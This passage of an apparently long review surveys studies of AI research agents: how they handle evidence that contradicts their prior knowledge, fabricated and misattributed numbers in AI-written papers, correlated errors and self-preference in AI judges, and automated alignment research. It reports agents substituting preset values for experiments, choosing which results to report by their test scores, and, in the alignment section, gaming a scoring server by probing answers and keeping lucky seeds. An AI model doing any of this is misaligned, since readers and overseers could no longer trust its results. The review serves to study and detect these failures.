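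### Hiding what the agent already knows

An agent might ignore reversed evidence because it can't analyse the data well, or because it already has an answer. To distinguish between these explanations, Zhang and Li took ten of the questions and replaced every gene name with an arbitrary code in both the data and the text.

| Claude models, ten gene questions | Real names | Codes |
|---|---|---|
| Score without data | 87% | 27% |
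| Score with data | 94% | 91% |
| Followed reversed evidence | 58% | 93% |
| Evidence-grounded accuracy | 39% | 69% |

The agents could no longer answer from memory, yet they did almost as well as before when given the data, and they nearly always followed a reversal. The two GPT models changed in the same way. The agents were therefore able to do the analysis all along, but something about the familiar names kept them from relying on it. Across all 18 questions, however, the Claude agents followed reversals about as often when they had answered correctly without data (62 percent) as when they had not (57 percent), which fits this explanation less well.

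The agents could recall little about four synthetic problems from another benchmark, GeneBench-Pro. Opus passed 42 percent of its runs on the original data, Sonnet 17 percent and Haiku none. When the data changed, the Claude agents' answers changed as they should in 53 percent of runs. Two runs on identical data agreed slightly less often, 47 percent of the time. In one problem, Opus estimated a difference between two groups of samples as 1.87, and after Zhang and Li swapped the groups, it answered −1.87. Its answer had changed exactly as it should, but Opus scored zero both times because the true values were 2.40 and −2.40. Grounded answers can be inaccurate, and the agents' main weakness on these problems was the quality of their analysis.

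### When an agent should distrust the data

Keeping an old answer is sometimes the rational response to strange data. In one reversal, Zhang and Li moved the measurements for the gene RHO from rods to cones, the two main types of light-sensitive cell in the eye. RHO is a textbook marker of rods. Sonnet found that the gene was about 70 times as active in cones, rightly suspected the file, concluded that someone had mislabelled the column, and answered "rods".

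Suppose an agent is 99.9 percent sure that RHO marks rods, and that 1 percent of data files have their labels mixed up. If a file shows RHO marking cones, the agent's confidence should fall only to about 91 percent, because a labelling error is still more likely than an error in the textbooks.

This defence doesn't cover most of the failures. In most runs that kept the original answer, the agent never mentioned a conflict. Some reversals were also biologically ordinary, such as a shift in which cell types become more common during an illness, and agents followed only 67 percent of these. Even a justified refusal to follow the data misleads readers if the paper doesn't report it. Suppose a hundred agents each analyse a different dataset and fall back on the textbook whenever their data contradict it. Readers would see a hundred confirmations of the textbook and never learn about the datasets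 that might have corrected it.

Prior knowledge can reasonably influence what an agent concludes, but it shouldn't change the agent's estimate of what the data contain. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026) describes a design that can distinguish these two influences. Agents analyse identical synthetic data in which the supposed cause of an outcome is labelled COVID-19 vaccination, alcohol use or "exposure X". A sensible analyst might demand stronger evidence before blaming the vaccine, but should estimate the same effect size under all three labels.

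There is already evidence that agents' estimates can shift. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) gave agents the same data but different personas, and the agents often reached opposite conclusions that matched their personas' beliefs. Forty-two teams of human researchers had previously analyzed one of the datasets, on immigration, and their estimates differed with their ideology. The agents reproduced 72 percent of that difference. Reviewers seldom noticed a problem. 86 percent of the agents' reports passed an AI review of their methods, and 78 percent satisfied a majority of human experts. The personas were a kind of instruction, so the result is more like Fa and Culjak's vitamin D example than like an agent misled by its own beliefs. It also suggests that human researchers are even more prone than agents to reach conclusions that match their beliefs.

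### Laws that differ from the published ones

Agents in the experiments described so far received a fixed dataset. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) let agents choose their own measurements. For each of 118 problems from six scientific disciplines, the researchers altered a published formula, usually by adding to its structure, and built a simulator based on the new formula. Fourteen models then queried the simulators and tried to work out the new formulas.

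Every model could write down eleven of the published formulas without data. On these problems, the models recovered at least the published part of the law 92 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent on the 46 problems whose formula no model could write down this way. But they recovered the complete altered law in only 12 to 13 percent of cases in both groups. All fourteen models found the published form of the Beer–Lambert law, which describes how materials absorb light, but none found the alteration.

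Familiarity therefore helped with the old part of the law and made no visible difference to the new part, whereas in the gene experiment familiar names seemed to do harm. Newer models did much better on this law-recovery task. GPT-6 recovered 42 percent of the complete laws, the highest share, and its average score for recovering a law's structure was 14 points higher than GPT-5.5's.

*Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026) placed twelve models in simulated worlds with altered physics. The models could handle objects and build tools, but they were given no research task and no hint that anything was unusual. Only one model discovered any of the altered laws.

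### Tests with shuffled data

Null data provide a different kind of test, in which the right response is to find nothing. *Phantom Evidence* (Kamitani and Shirakawa, 2026) argues that AI makes such tests more important, because it can easily produce convincing results for false claims as well as true ones. Suppose an analysis looks convincing 90 percent of the time if an effect is real and 2 percent of the time if it isn't. A convincing result then multiplies the odds of a real effect by 45. If an agent instead runs 20 independent analyses and reports the most convincing one, the chance of a convincing result when there is no effect rises from 2 percent to 33 percent. The result then multiplies the odds by only about 3, however good the writing and figures are.

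In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026) ran such a test on GPT-5.2-Codex, a coding agent that newer models have since replaced. They used 11 real datasets, each with a yes-or-no question, such as whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. The agent answered on a scale from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes). The researchers produced null data by shuffling each column independently, which destroys any relationship between the columns.

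They also made five kinds of change that shouldn't matter to a competent analyst. They added irrelevant columns, replaced the column names with generic ones, mixed up the names while leaving the descriptions correct, or began the question with a strong hint that the answer was yes or that it was no. The agent analysed each dataset 20 times with each of these changes, which gave 100 answers on the real data and another 100 on the shuffled data. Two checks then compared the answers:

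- The Yes check asks whether the average answer on the real data is reliably above 50.
- The Overlap check asks whether answers on the real data differ from those on the shuffled data. The overlap is 0 if the two distributions are entirely separate and 1 if they are identical, and a dataset passes if it is below 0.2.

An agent that answered from memory would give similar answers on real and shuffled data, so it would fail the second check even if its answer was true.

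Five datasets passed both checks and five failed both. The remaining one, about Californian schools, passed the Yes check with an average of 55.8 but failed the overlap check with an overlap of 0.28. A dataset on mortgages passed both, with a lower average of 53.5 and an overlap of only 0.10. The average answer alone would have made the less trustworthy conclusion, about schools, look stronger than the one about mortgages.

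The five double failures are not necessarily mistakes, since the agent's average answer on those datasets was "no". Relying on a single run is dangerous, because on each of the 11 datasets at least one run supported a "yes". The agent sometimes gave a strong "yes" even on shuffled data. In the cases Rewolinski and colleagues inspected, it had either misunderstood statistical significance or tried several tests and relied on the one with the lowest p-value.

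Asking an AI to estimate a conclusion's stability was a poor substitute for rerunning the analysis. A supervising agent read each analysis and estimated how many of 100 reruns, with slightly different but reasonable choices, would give a more positive answer. Its estimates correlated with the actual share at 0.34 on the real data and only 0.18 on the shuffled data, where a warning would have been most useful.

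Human analysts are not clearly more consistent. Of the 29 human teams that analysed the red-card data for an earlier project, 76 percent concluded yes, compared with 86 percent of the agent's runs, and the teams' conclusions were more spread out. The checks also have limitations. They screen only positive conclusions, so they would never flag an agent that missed every real effect. The datasets come from published research that the agent may have seen in training. The outcome also depends on the choice of null data. When Rewolinski and colleagues replaced pure noise with a very weak effect, the mortgage and red-card datasets no longer passed both checks.

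### Right results with wrong explanations

An agent's numbers can depend on the data while its explanation of them does not. Eulig (2026) studied this in *Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism* with a simulated light detector embedded in ice. Muons and electrons produce flashes of light as they pass, and the agents had to find out whether the photons' arrival times could tell the two particles apart. One measure known to work is the share of photons that arrive within a nanosecond of the first. It is higher for muons because part of a muon's straight track sends a sharp burst of light toward the detector.

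Three runs of Claude Opus 4.6 used a slightly different measure, the share of photons in the first fifth or quarter of each flash. At 10 metres the share was 0.92 for electrons and 0.69 for muons, which separates the particles well. The agents attributed the difference to light from electrons arriving in a sharper early burst. Their own data contradicted this, since 37 percent of muon photons arrived in the first nanosecond, compared with 17 percent of electron photons. The share was higher for electrons because their flashes contained about eight times as many photons, and a few late ones stretched the total duration so that most of the others fell into the first quarter. At 25 metres both particles produced only about four photons per flash, and the difference in share vanished.

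Eulig counted a run as having a correct answer but a wrong mechanism if the result held up when recomputed, but the agent gave an explanation that contradicted its own data or claimed the explanation applied more widely than it had tested. How often this happened depended on the prompt.

| Prompt | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Open question only | 3 of 5 | 0 of 2 |
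| Five required steps, including a search for flaws | 0 of 5 | 2 of 2 |
| The good measure supplied and explained | 0 of 5 | 0 of 2 |
| Background containing a false claim | 1 of 5 | 1 of 2 |
| All | 4 of 20 | 3 of 8 |

Claude appeared to stop making the error under the five-step prompt, but three of the five runs only counted photons and offered no theory that could be wrong. Both Gemini models made the error under the same prompt. When given the good measure, all five Claude runs used it correctly and noticed that it became unreliable at 25 metres. When the background contained a false claim, all five rejected it because their data disagreed. But an agent that checks a supplied claim against its data may not check its own claims. One of the five runs that rejected the false claim then defended its choice of measure by asserting that muon light spreads over 10 to 15 nanoseconds, although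 its table gave 6.7 nanoseconds at 10 metres.

A wrong explanation matters because other researchers use it to judge where else a result applies. Eulig's regime-shift check tests an agent's explanation in a setting that the agent didn't use to support it, such as another distance. Someone derives a prediction for that setting from the explanation and compares it with the data. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, argued that electron light always has the wider spread of arrival times, but its own runs at 20 and 25 metres showed the reverse.

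This check caught four of the seven errors. Catching the other three required computing the good measure on the agent's data, which someone can do only if they already know what that measure is. Eulig devised both checks after finding the errors, so their success rate on new cases is unknown. A wrong explanation can also predict the next setting correctly by chance. The study covers one simulation and older models, and Eulig classified all the runs alone. It shows that the failure exists, but not how common it is.

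*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) reports that, on science problems with known answers, between 8 and 44 percent of the answers marked correct came from shortcuts, depending on the model. These shortcuts included guessing and trying numbers until one fitted. The share rose from 2 percent on common problems to 37 percent on a very hard exam. Some of these shortcuts use the information in the problem, so they are less serious than an explanation that the data contradict.

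### What agents do with evidence as they work

Other researchers have looked for the same faults in the written records of agents' work. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) ran three models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, more than 25,000 times on tasks from eight scientific domains. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 label the steps in a sample of the records as hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgements, updates or commitments, and mark how the steps were connected. Human experts also labelled 25 records and agreed with the model about 96 percent of the time.

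In 68 percent of the records, the agent obtained a result but did not use it. In 53 percent it stated a hypothesis it never tested, and in just 26 percent it revised a belief because evidence had refuted it.

The 68 percent is the share of records in which the agent ignored evidence at least once, not the share of evidence ignored. The rate was highest, at 82 percent, in routine computational work, where the agents performed best, so an ignored result was often harmless. The 26 percent is a share of all records, including those in which the agent's first idea was right and it had nothing to revise. The figures are more worrying for tasks that required agents to form and test hypotheses, such as identifying unknown ions in a solution, because agents still ignored evidence in 60 percent of those records and were unlikely to succeed several times in a row. All three models are now out of date.

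An agent may also revise its beliefs without recording the change. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) found that a planning agent moved from hypotheses to tests to evidence to new hypotheses, but never stated a belief and then updated it. When researchers had an agent record its confidence in each hypothesis before and after testing, they could not tell whether the hypotheses it was most confident in deserved that confidence or had not been severely tested.

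*DISCERN* (Huang, Tapia-Pacheco and colleagues, September 2026) is a benchmark that tested eight newer models on 203 life-science tasks at three levels. At the first level, agents had to find faults planted in real data, or accept the data if they were sound. At the second, they ran an analysis that might contain a trap, such as a default setting that gives a complete but misleading result. Graders scored the result, whether the agent recognised the problem, its choice of method, and whether its conclusion reflected the remaining uncertainty. At the third level, agents proposed hypotheses and defended them against three AI critics. An AI judge scored the agents' use of evidence, reasoning and novelty, and the human researchers reviewed its verdicts.

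GPT-6 Astra scored highest overall, with 78 out of 100, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 with 76 each. Across all models, 61 percent of attempts at the first level were perfect, 34 percent at the second and under 1 percent at the third. Agents often recognised a problem but didn't fully account for it in their conclusions. Of the second-level attempts that got full marks for recognising a problem, 30 percent got only half marks for reflecting it in the conclusion. This resembles the runs in which agents noticed that PECAM1 was missing and chose it anyway.

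For some third-level tasks, the researchers first asked each model what it expected, and used the task only if the evidence contradicted the answer. Kimi K3 accepted the evidence and proposed a hypothesis in 92 percent of these cases, Opus 5 in 62 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol in 21 percent. GPT-6 Astra declined to propose a hypothesis in every case, although it did follow unexpected evidence in a separate set of physics tasks. Each model had only about a dozen cases. The researchers had also altered some of the evidence, so refusing to build on it was often defensible, and a higher acceptance rate does not clearly indicate a better scientist.

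The agents also rejected a lot of sound data. Each model received eight sound datasets at the first level, and together the models accepted only 19 of the 64. Opus 5 accepted five of its eight, and GPT-6 Astra accepted one. Rejecting sound data can bias a conclusion as badly as ignoring evidence does if agents are quicker to reject data that surprise them. This happened in the battery study, where an agent discarded the cells that disagreed with the simulator.

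## Audits of AI-written research and of AI reviewers

Rerunning an agent on altered data is rarely practical once its paper is finished. It is easier to check whether the paper accurately describes what the agent did. If it doesn't, readers are misled about the evidence for its conclusion.

### Flaws that don't show in the paper

*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) tested two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, for four flaws that can make machine learning results look better than they are. The systems had to develop methods for working out a hidden rule that accepts or rejects strings of coloured shapes. Luo and colleagues invented the task so that the systems could not have seen it in training.

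One flaw in AI-written research is choosing easy datasets. The AI Scientist v2 and Agent Laboratory could choose from 20 datasets of increasing difficulty, all with meaningless names. When The AI Scientist v2 was told the best previous score on each dataset, 47 percent of its choices came from the easiest of five difficulty groups, compared with 18 percent when it wasn't told. Agent Laboratory showed no preference for easy datasets, but in 82 percent of runs it took the first four on the list.

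Luo and colleagues tested whether the systems trained on the test data by flipping 20 or 30 percent of the labels, so that a sound method could hardly score above 80 or 70 percent, respectively. Neither system trained on the test data. But in a few runs, each system used only part of the data or generated its own, and the papers did not always disclose this. The researchers also found no sign that the systems reported only the more flattering of two equally valid measures.

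Both systems had the fourth flaw, selecting results after the fact. Each system runs several experiments and scores them to decide which one to report. Luo and colleagues took five experiments and reversed the order of their test results, so that the one with the best training results had the worst test result. The systems still favoured experiments with good test results, even when the training results were poor. Selecting this way makes a method look better than it is, because a high test score can be partly luck. If five methods all have a true accuracy of 70 percent and make independent errors, the best of them will score 71.7 percent on average on a test of 1,000 questions. The best of a hundred would score 73.6 percent.

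Readers cannot notice this from a paper that describes only the winning experiment. Luo and colleagues had an AI auditor judge whether research was flawed. It was right 51 percent of the time when given only the paper, which is about chance, and 74 percent when also given the logs and code. Luo and colleagues recommend that journals require the logs and code.

### Checking every number

In *FabScore*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) checked papers one result at a time. A coding agent lists the numerical results and figures in a paper, then looks for contradictions in the code and saved logs. It runs the code if reading it doesn't settle the matter, and classifies each result as verified, fabricated or impossible to check. "Fabricated" here means any mismatch between the paper and the data, procedure or output, so it includes programming errors as well as invented results.

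Six AI researchers checked the 144 results that FabScore had flagged as fabricated in 30 papers and confirmed 142 of them, a precision of 98.6 percent. They did not look for fabrications that FabScore had missed, and there were probably many. FabScore ran these checks with the coding agent Claude Code. When another agent, Codex, checked the same papers, it flagged 337 results, and the researchers confirmed 270 of them. Claude Code may therefore have missed nearly half of the fabrications, although the two agents may also have counted results differently.

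FabScore used Claude Code to check 6,978 results from 144 papers and classified 21.2 percent as fabricated. The papers came from three automated systems and from Agents4Science, a 2025 conference for papers with AI as the main author.

| Source | Papers | Results verified | Impossible to check | Fabricated | Papers with a fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist (2024) | 30 | 83% | 4% | 14% | 43% |
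| MLR-Agent (2025) | 30 | 42% | 7% | 51% | 50% |
| Agents4Science, accepted | 27 | 20% | 69% | 12% | 59% |
| Agents4Science, rejected | 27 | 30% | 17% | 54% | 82% |
| FARS (2026) | 30 | 98% | 2% | 0.4% | 10% |

The accepted conference papers look much better than the rejected ones partly because FabScore could check so few of their results. Of the results it could check, 37 percent were fabricated in the accepted papers and 64 percent in the rejected ones. FARS, the newest system, fabricated results far less often than the others, so automated research can avoid frequent fabrication.

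Most fabrications concerned the experimental procedure. In 45 percent of these cases, the code used preset or simulated values instead of running part of the experiment. One conference paper reported a success rate of 85.5 percent, but its code produced that figure by adding random noise to a preset rate of 85 percent. The result was ungrounded because it would have been about the same however well the method worked.

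FabScore would miss some ungrounded results. It would pass the battery paper, as well as an accurate paper by an agent that would have ignored the data if they had come out differently.

### Real numbers from the wrong source

*Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani et al., 2026) examined the work of newer agents and found few invented results. Nine agents each wrote a follow-up to each of 15 recent papers in the physical and computational sciences. An AI judge, GPT-6 Astra, assessed each of the 135 submissions four times, and only 21 passed its integrity check. The judge almost never found preset values or copied code. The usual problem was a paper that described slightly different work from what the agent had done. For example, one paper reported 400 rounds of training, but the logs showed 320.

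Alfaqeeh and colleagues then traced numbers from 18 of these submissions by hand. Of 211 reported results, 53 did not come from the right source. Of those 53, 47 appeared in the agent's files as a different quantity. One paper reported the result of a single run as the average of three. Another gave 1.57 as a multiplier, although the only 1.57 in the files was a time in seconds. After correcting for how they chose the sample, the team estimated that 81 percent of unsupported numbers were misattributed in this way.

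Searching the agent's files for a number would miss most of these errors. Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore wrote a program that compares the words around a number in the paper with the labels in the files, and checks that slightly different numbers would not match equally well. The program certified 85 numbers, of which 78 were correctly attributed. But it certified only about a third of all correctly attributed numbers, so a failure to certify a number is only weak evidence that it is misattributed. Given the same evidence as the human annotators, Claude Opus 5.5 accepted nearly all the correctly attributed numbers, but also 19 of the 47 misattributed ones.

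The pass rate depended heavily on the judge. In a sample of 30 submissions, GPT-6 Astra passed 6 and Opus 5.5 passed 12. GPT-6 Astra had also given the best marks to the agent that ran on GPT-6 Astra, passing 11 of its 15 papers. Favouritism is an unlikely explanation, because Opus also rated the submissions of OpenAI's agents highest. The matching program, which doesn't use an AI model, also certified 76 percent of the numbers in GPT-6 Astra's papers, compared with 8 to 17 percent for the agents from other developers.

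Preset values often replaced experiments in the papers that Chen and colleagues checked. Newer agents may have largely stopped making this substitution, but the comparison is rough because the two audits used different tasks and definitions.

### What reviewers notice

Chen and colleagues also looked at the AI reviews of the conference papers. The reviews raised concerns about 142 (13.8 percent) of the 1,027 fabrications that FabScore had found in 38 of these papers. Of the reviews that raised concerns, 63 percent relied on contradictions within the paper, and only 4 percent on a mismatch between the paper and the code. These reviewers were mostly checking coherence, so they would usually miss a fabricated number that fitted the rest of the paper. *BadScientist* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI reviewers also accepted some fabricated papers even after noting integrity concerns.

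*FARS* (2026) states that current automated reviewers are not designed to detect fabricated content. The developers had human experts review FARS's papers and combined the reviews with an audit of the source files.

Reviewers do much better with good records and help searching them. In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) describe a research system that saves every step, including the code and data at that point. They inserted errors into the system's claims and had an AI auditor look for them. The auditor's F1 score, which penalises both missed errors and false alarms, was 96.5 percent. In a separate study, the share of people's findings that matched an inserted error was nine times as high when they could question an audit agent as when they had only the paper and code.

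The audit agents also found that DiscoveryAgent had gained access to the test data while developing a model. Because they had more than a paper to work from, Queen and colleagues were able to find the round in which this happened, return to an earlier checkpoint, block the access and repeat the affected work.

The 96.5 percent figure isn't directly comparable with the 74 percent in Luo and colleagues' study. An auditor with a complete record can find an inserted error because it contradicts the record, but has to recognise a poor choice of dataset without any such contradiction.

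A reviewer can also reject a flawed argument for the wrong reason, and the real flaw may then survive the revision. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) tests for this with solutions in which experts have marked the errors. Its five datasets include 222 usable medical solutions, 382 in science, 190 in mathematics and 1,266 items on programming, plus 372 answers about law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. In most of the tasks, a model must judge whether a solution is correct and, if it is flawed, identify the same error as the expert. One set of programming items consists of arguments that reach the right verdict on a program but misidentify its errors. Recchia and colleagues tested eight models from 2024 and 2025 and found that performance varied widely. They suggest using the weaker models as judges in experiments on how to supervise more capable AI.

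### How independent AI judges are

Using several AI reviewers helps only if they make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), cited earlier, tested 71 models on 14,042 questions and found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time. In a second dataset, with 349 models and 12,032 questions that mostly had ten options, they did so 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

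Kim and colleagues also examined the use of one model's answers as the answer key for grading other models. This method overstates the accuracy of weaker models, because it marks wrong answers correct when they match the key. It also understates the accuracy of stronger models, because it marks their correct answers wrong when the key is wrong.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured the similarity of two models by

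(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

where the expected agreement is that of two independent models with the same accuracies. For example, two models that are each right on 90 percent of yes-or-no questions would agree on 82 percent of them by chance. If they actually agree on 91 percent, their similarity is 0.5.

Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the answers of 39 others to 8,707 hard questions. The judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. One Qwen model accepted 71 percent of a smaller Qwen model's answers and 67 percent of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51 percent versus 41 percent). Among 130 models, the mistakes of the more capable ones were more alike. Goel and colleagues note that these findings are correlations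 from multiple-choice tests, and that they had no way to make a model less similar without also making it less capable.

The loss of independence can be expressed as an effective number of judges. If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, they provide about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on three sets of 1,000 questions about what follows from a short text. On the first set, the average correlation was 0.39, which makes the nine judges worth 2.2 independent ones. With this correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 91 percent of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never have been unanimously wrong. Better ways of counting the votes recovered at most 11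 percent of the lost accuracy.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, repeated the exercise with newer models in September. The judges had to pick the better answer in each of 400 pairs. The leading models came from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google, and the weaker ones were small models that anyone can download.

| Panel | Average accuracy of a judge | Error correlation | Effective number | Accuracy of majority vote |
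|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten weak judges (five models, two prompts each) | 63% | 0.18 | 3.8 | 60.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Those three and three Gemini models | 89% | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| Six leading and five weak models | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

GPT-5.6-Sol, Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from different companies, but all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Adding five weak models to the six leading ones doubled the effective number of judges and made the majority slightly more accurate. But a panel of only those first three models was the most accurate, since independence doesn't help much if the extra judges are often wrong. On a second set of 300 pairs, about the safety of answers, the mixed panel was the most accurate, at 71.3 percent compared with 68.0 percent for the three models.

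A different kind of AI judge may not solve the problem. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with two specialised judging models from separate vendors and found that their errors were correlated too.

Some shared "errors" are mistakes in the answer key. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) tested 37 models on more than 12,000 questions and looked for cases where they all gave the same answer that was marked wrong. In at least one such case, the models agreed because the question was flawed. Kohli's answer key was the majority view of 100 people, so some shared errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. The effective number for human annotators was higher, between 4.0 and 5.8, but the comparison favours people because their majority defined the right answer.

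### Judges that prefer their own answers

A model that reviews its own work may be especially lenient. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, reports that every AI judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. The answers carried no names, and adding them reduced the effect by about 8 percent, so concealing names offers little protection. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found the same bias in judges that scored answers against detailed criteria.

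Self-preference in a model used as a judge is hard to separate from ordinary incompetence, because a model that gets a hard question wrong will often fail to recognise a wrong answer to it, regardless of its source. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore compares how often a judge favours its own wrong answer with how often it favours a wrong answer from an equally capable model, and counts only the excess as self-preference.

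Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, found that LLM judges did not favour their own selections when the source was hidden. The judges rated selections rather than written answers, so there was no writing style to recognise. Labelling a selection as the judge's own raised its score, and labelling it as another's lowered it, whether or not the label was true.

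In this experiment, hiding the labels was enough, while in the medical study something in the answers themselves seems to have appealed to the judges. For a research pipeline, the cause matters mainly for choosing a remedy. Hiding the labels can remove their effect, but it doesn't help a judge recognise an error that it would have made itself.

### Scattered errors

The strongest evidence against a drift towards shared false beliefs comes from a study of how consistent AI errors are. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave models the same tasks repeatedly and divided their errors into two parts:

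error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error that remains after averaging over many attempts, and variance measures how much the attempts differ. A model's error is all bias if it always gives the same wrong answer, and mostly variance if it gives a different wrong answer each time.

One study tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3 models on science questions, programming tasks and safety tests. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Larger models made more consistent errors on easy tasks, but on hard tasks their errors were no more consistent than those of smaller models, and sometimes less so.

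Scattered errors are less likely to produce a shared false theory because they contradict one another. Suppose an agent answers a question correctly 40 percent of the time. If its wrong answers are all the same, three independent attempts will all give that wrong answer 22 percent of the time, and the most common answer across many attempts will almost certainly be wrong. If its wrong answers are spread evenly over six possibilities, three attempts will agree on a wrong one only 0.6 percent of the time, and the most common answer across many attempts will almost certainly be right. The agent is equally accurate in both cases, but repeating the work exposes its errors only in the second.

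This protection depends on repeating the work and reporting every attempt. If an agent runs an analysis once and stores the answer in a shared memory, many later papers can end up relying on a random error. Selection can also turn scattered errors into a consistent bias, as the discarding rule did in the battery example.

Repeating the work, like taking a majority vote, doesn't remove bias, even if variance accounts for most of the error. Different models' errors are correlated, which purely random errors would not be, so they are partly systematic. Those correlations were measured on short tasks, though, and Hägele and colleagues' results suggest that random errors matter more in long ones.

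The study doesn't cover the errors that would matter most in a mistaken paradigm. It measures bias against a known target, such as a correct answer or a program's tests, so it can't detect a mistake in the target itself. It also doesn't measure whether agents would consistently choose the same misleading question or proxy in open-ended research. The models it tested date from the summer of 2025, and newer ones may differ.

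The audits of research papers found both one-off and systematic errors. An agent that copies a number from a timer has probably made a slip that another run would not repeat. Both systems in Luo and colleagues' study chose which experiment to report by its test score, which exaggerates results every time.

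## What automated alignment projects have shown so far

Agents doing alignment research also tend to optimize for their test scores. Anthropic published two studies in 2026 in which agents worked on alignment problems with measurable outcomes, and both describe the agents' cheating as well as their successes.

### A weak teacher and a strong student

If AI systems become more capable than people, people will have to train them with flawed feedback. Researchers simulate this by having a weak model teach a stronger one. In spring 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave this problem to nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 (*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*).

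The teacher had 0.5 billion parameters and the student had 4 billion. The main task was to judge which of two chat responses was better. The agents had to train the student without any correct answers, using the teacher's unreliable ones. Their score was the "performance gap recovered":

(student's performance − teacher's performance) / (ceiling − teacher's performance)

where the ceiling is the performance of the same student when trained on correct answers. For example, if the teacher is right 60 percent of the time, the ceiling is 80 percent and the student reaches 75 percent, the score is 0.75.

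Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. The comparison favored the agents, because they worked for 800 hours in total and could invent new methods.

One agent's method, which built on contrast-consistent search, scored 0.93. The method relied heavily on consistency, but consistency alone could not determine which of the probe's two groups of statements was the true one. The agent therefore chose the version that agreed more often with the teacher's labels. It then adjusted the student to give confident answers that didn't depend on the order of the two responses.

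### How the agents gamed the score

The agents never received the correct answers to the test questions. They sent their predictions to a server, which returned only a score. But agents worked out the answers to the five questions they were least sure about by changing one answer at a time and seeing whether the score rose. Some also trained a model with many random seeds, kept the luckiest version and used it to train the next one.

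On two other tasks, agents found ways to ignore the teacher. When judging solutions to maths problems, they noticed that the most common answer was often correct. When judging computer programs, they ran the programs on their own tests. They also grouped the programs by the language model that wrote them and worked out which groups had more correct programs.

The researchers had not predicted these tricks, and the agents found new ones after each fix. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was about ten in hundreds of hours of work. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) states that the researchers detected and disqualified such entries.

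Some of the shortcuts in maths and programming also worked on held-out questions, which were harder or came from a different source, so testing on those questions couldn't expose them. Wen and colleagues therefore recommend trying methods on entirely new datasets.

Two methods from the chat task were tested on maths and programming, with different settings but the same design. The best method scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on programming, about twice the human result. The other scored 0.75 on maths but made results worse on programming, because it relied on the student's untrained guesses, which were much less accurate there.

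Wen and colleagues also tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It improved the result by half a percentage point, which was within the noise. Anthropic describes this as the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had scored 0.78 on the chat task, so the trial doesn't show how the highest-scoring method would have done. They suspect that they measured the large model's preferences too crudely, by asking it only for a one-letter answer.

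### Ten alignment failures

For their August study, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, built in stronger safeguards. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 trained small open models to stop misbehaving in ten ways, one at a time. Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours, repeating these steps:

1. An agent reads a shared survey of the literature and the other agents' results, then proposes a training method.
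2. It writes a short paper that explains the method and the reasons for it. The system freezes this text before any results exist, so the agent can't change its explanation to fit them.
3. One AI monitor checks the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as using benchmark questions or copying a stronger model's answers. Another checks that the code matches the paper.
4. The agent trains the model for about 30 minutes, and a separate program scores it on three to five benchmarks.

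The agents knew the names of these benchmarks but never saw the test questions. They also knew that a hidden benchmark existed, but not which one, and the operating system blocked them from reading its files.

On each visible benchmark, the researchers measured how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score a method had closed. They combined the results with a geometric mean, which rewards methods that improve every benchmark. A method that closes 80, 80 and 20 percent of three gaps scores about 50 percent, and one that fails to improve even one benchmark scores zero. The table lists the best scores Chen and colleagues reported.

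| Failure | Gap closed on visible benchmarks | Hidden benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a flawed reward | 96% | Choices in text adventures |
| Deception | 82% | New incentives to deceive |
| Obeying instructions planted in data | 79% | Agents using tools |
| Helping with disguised harmful requests | 67% | New kinds of disguise |
| Social bias | 60% | Scenes with two people |
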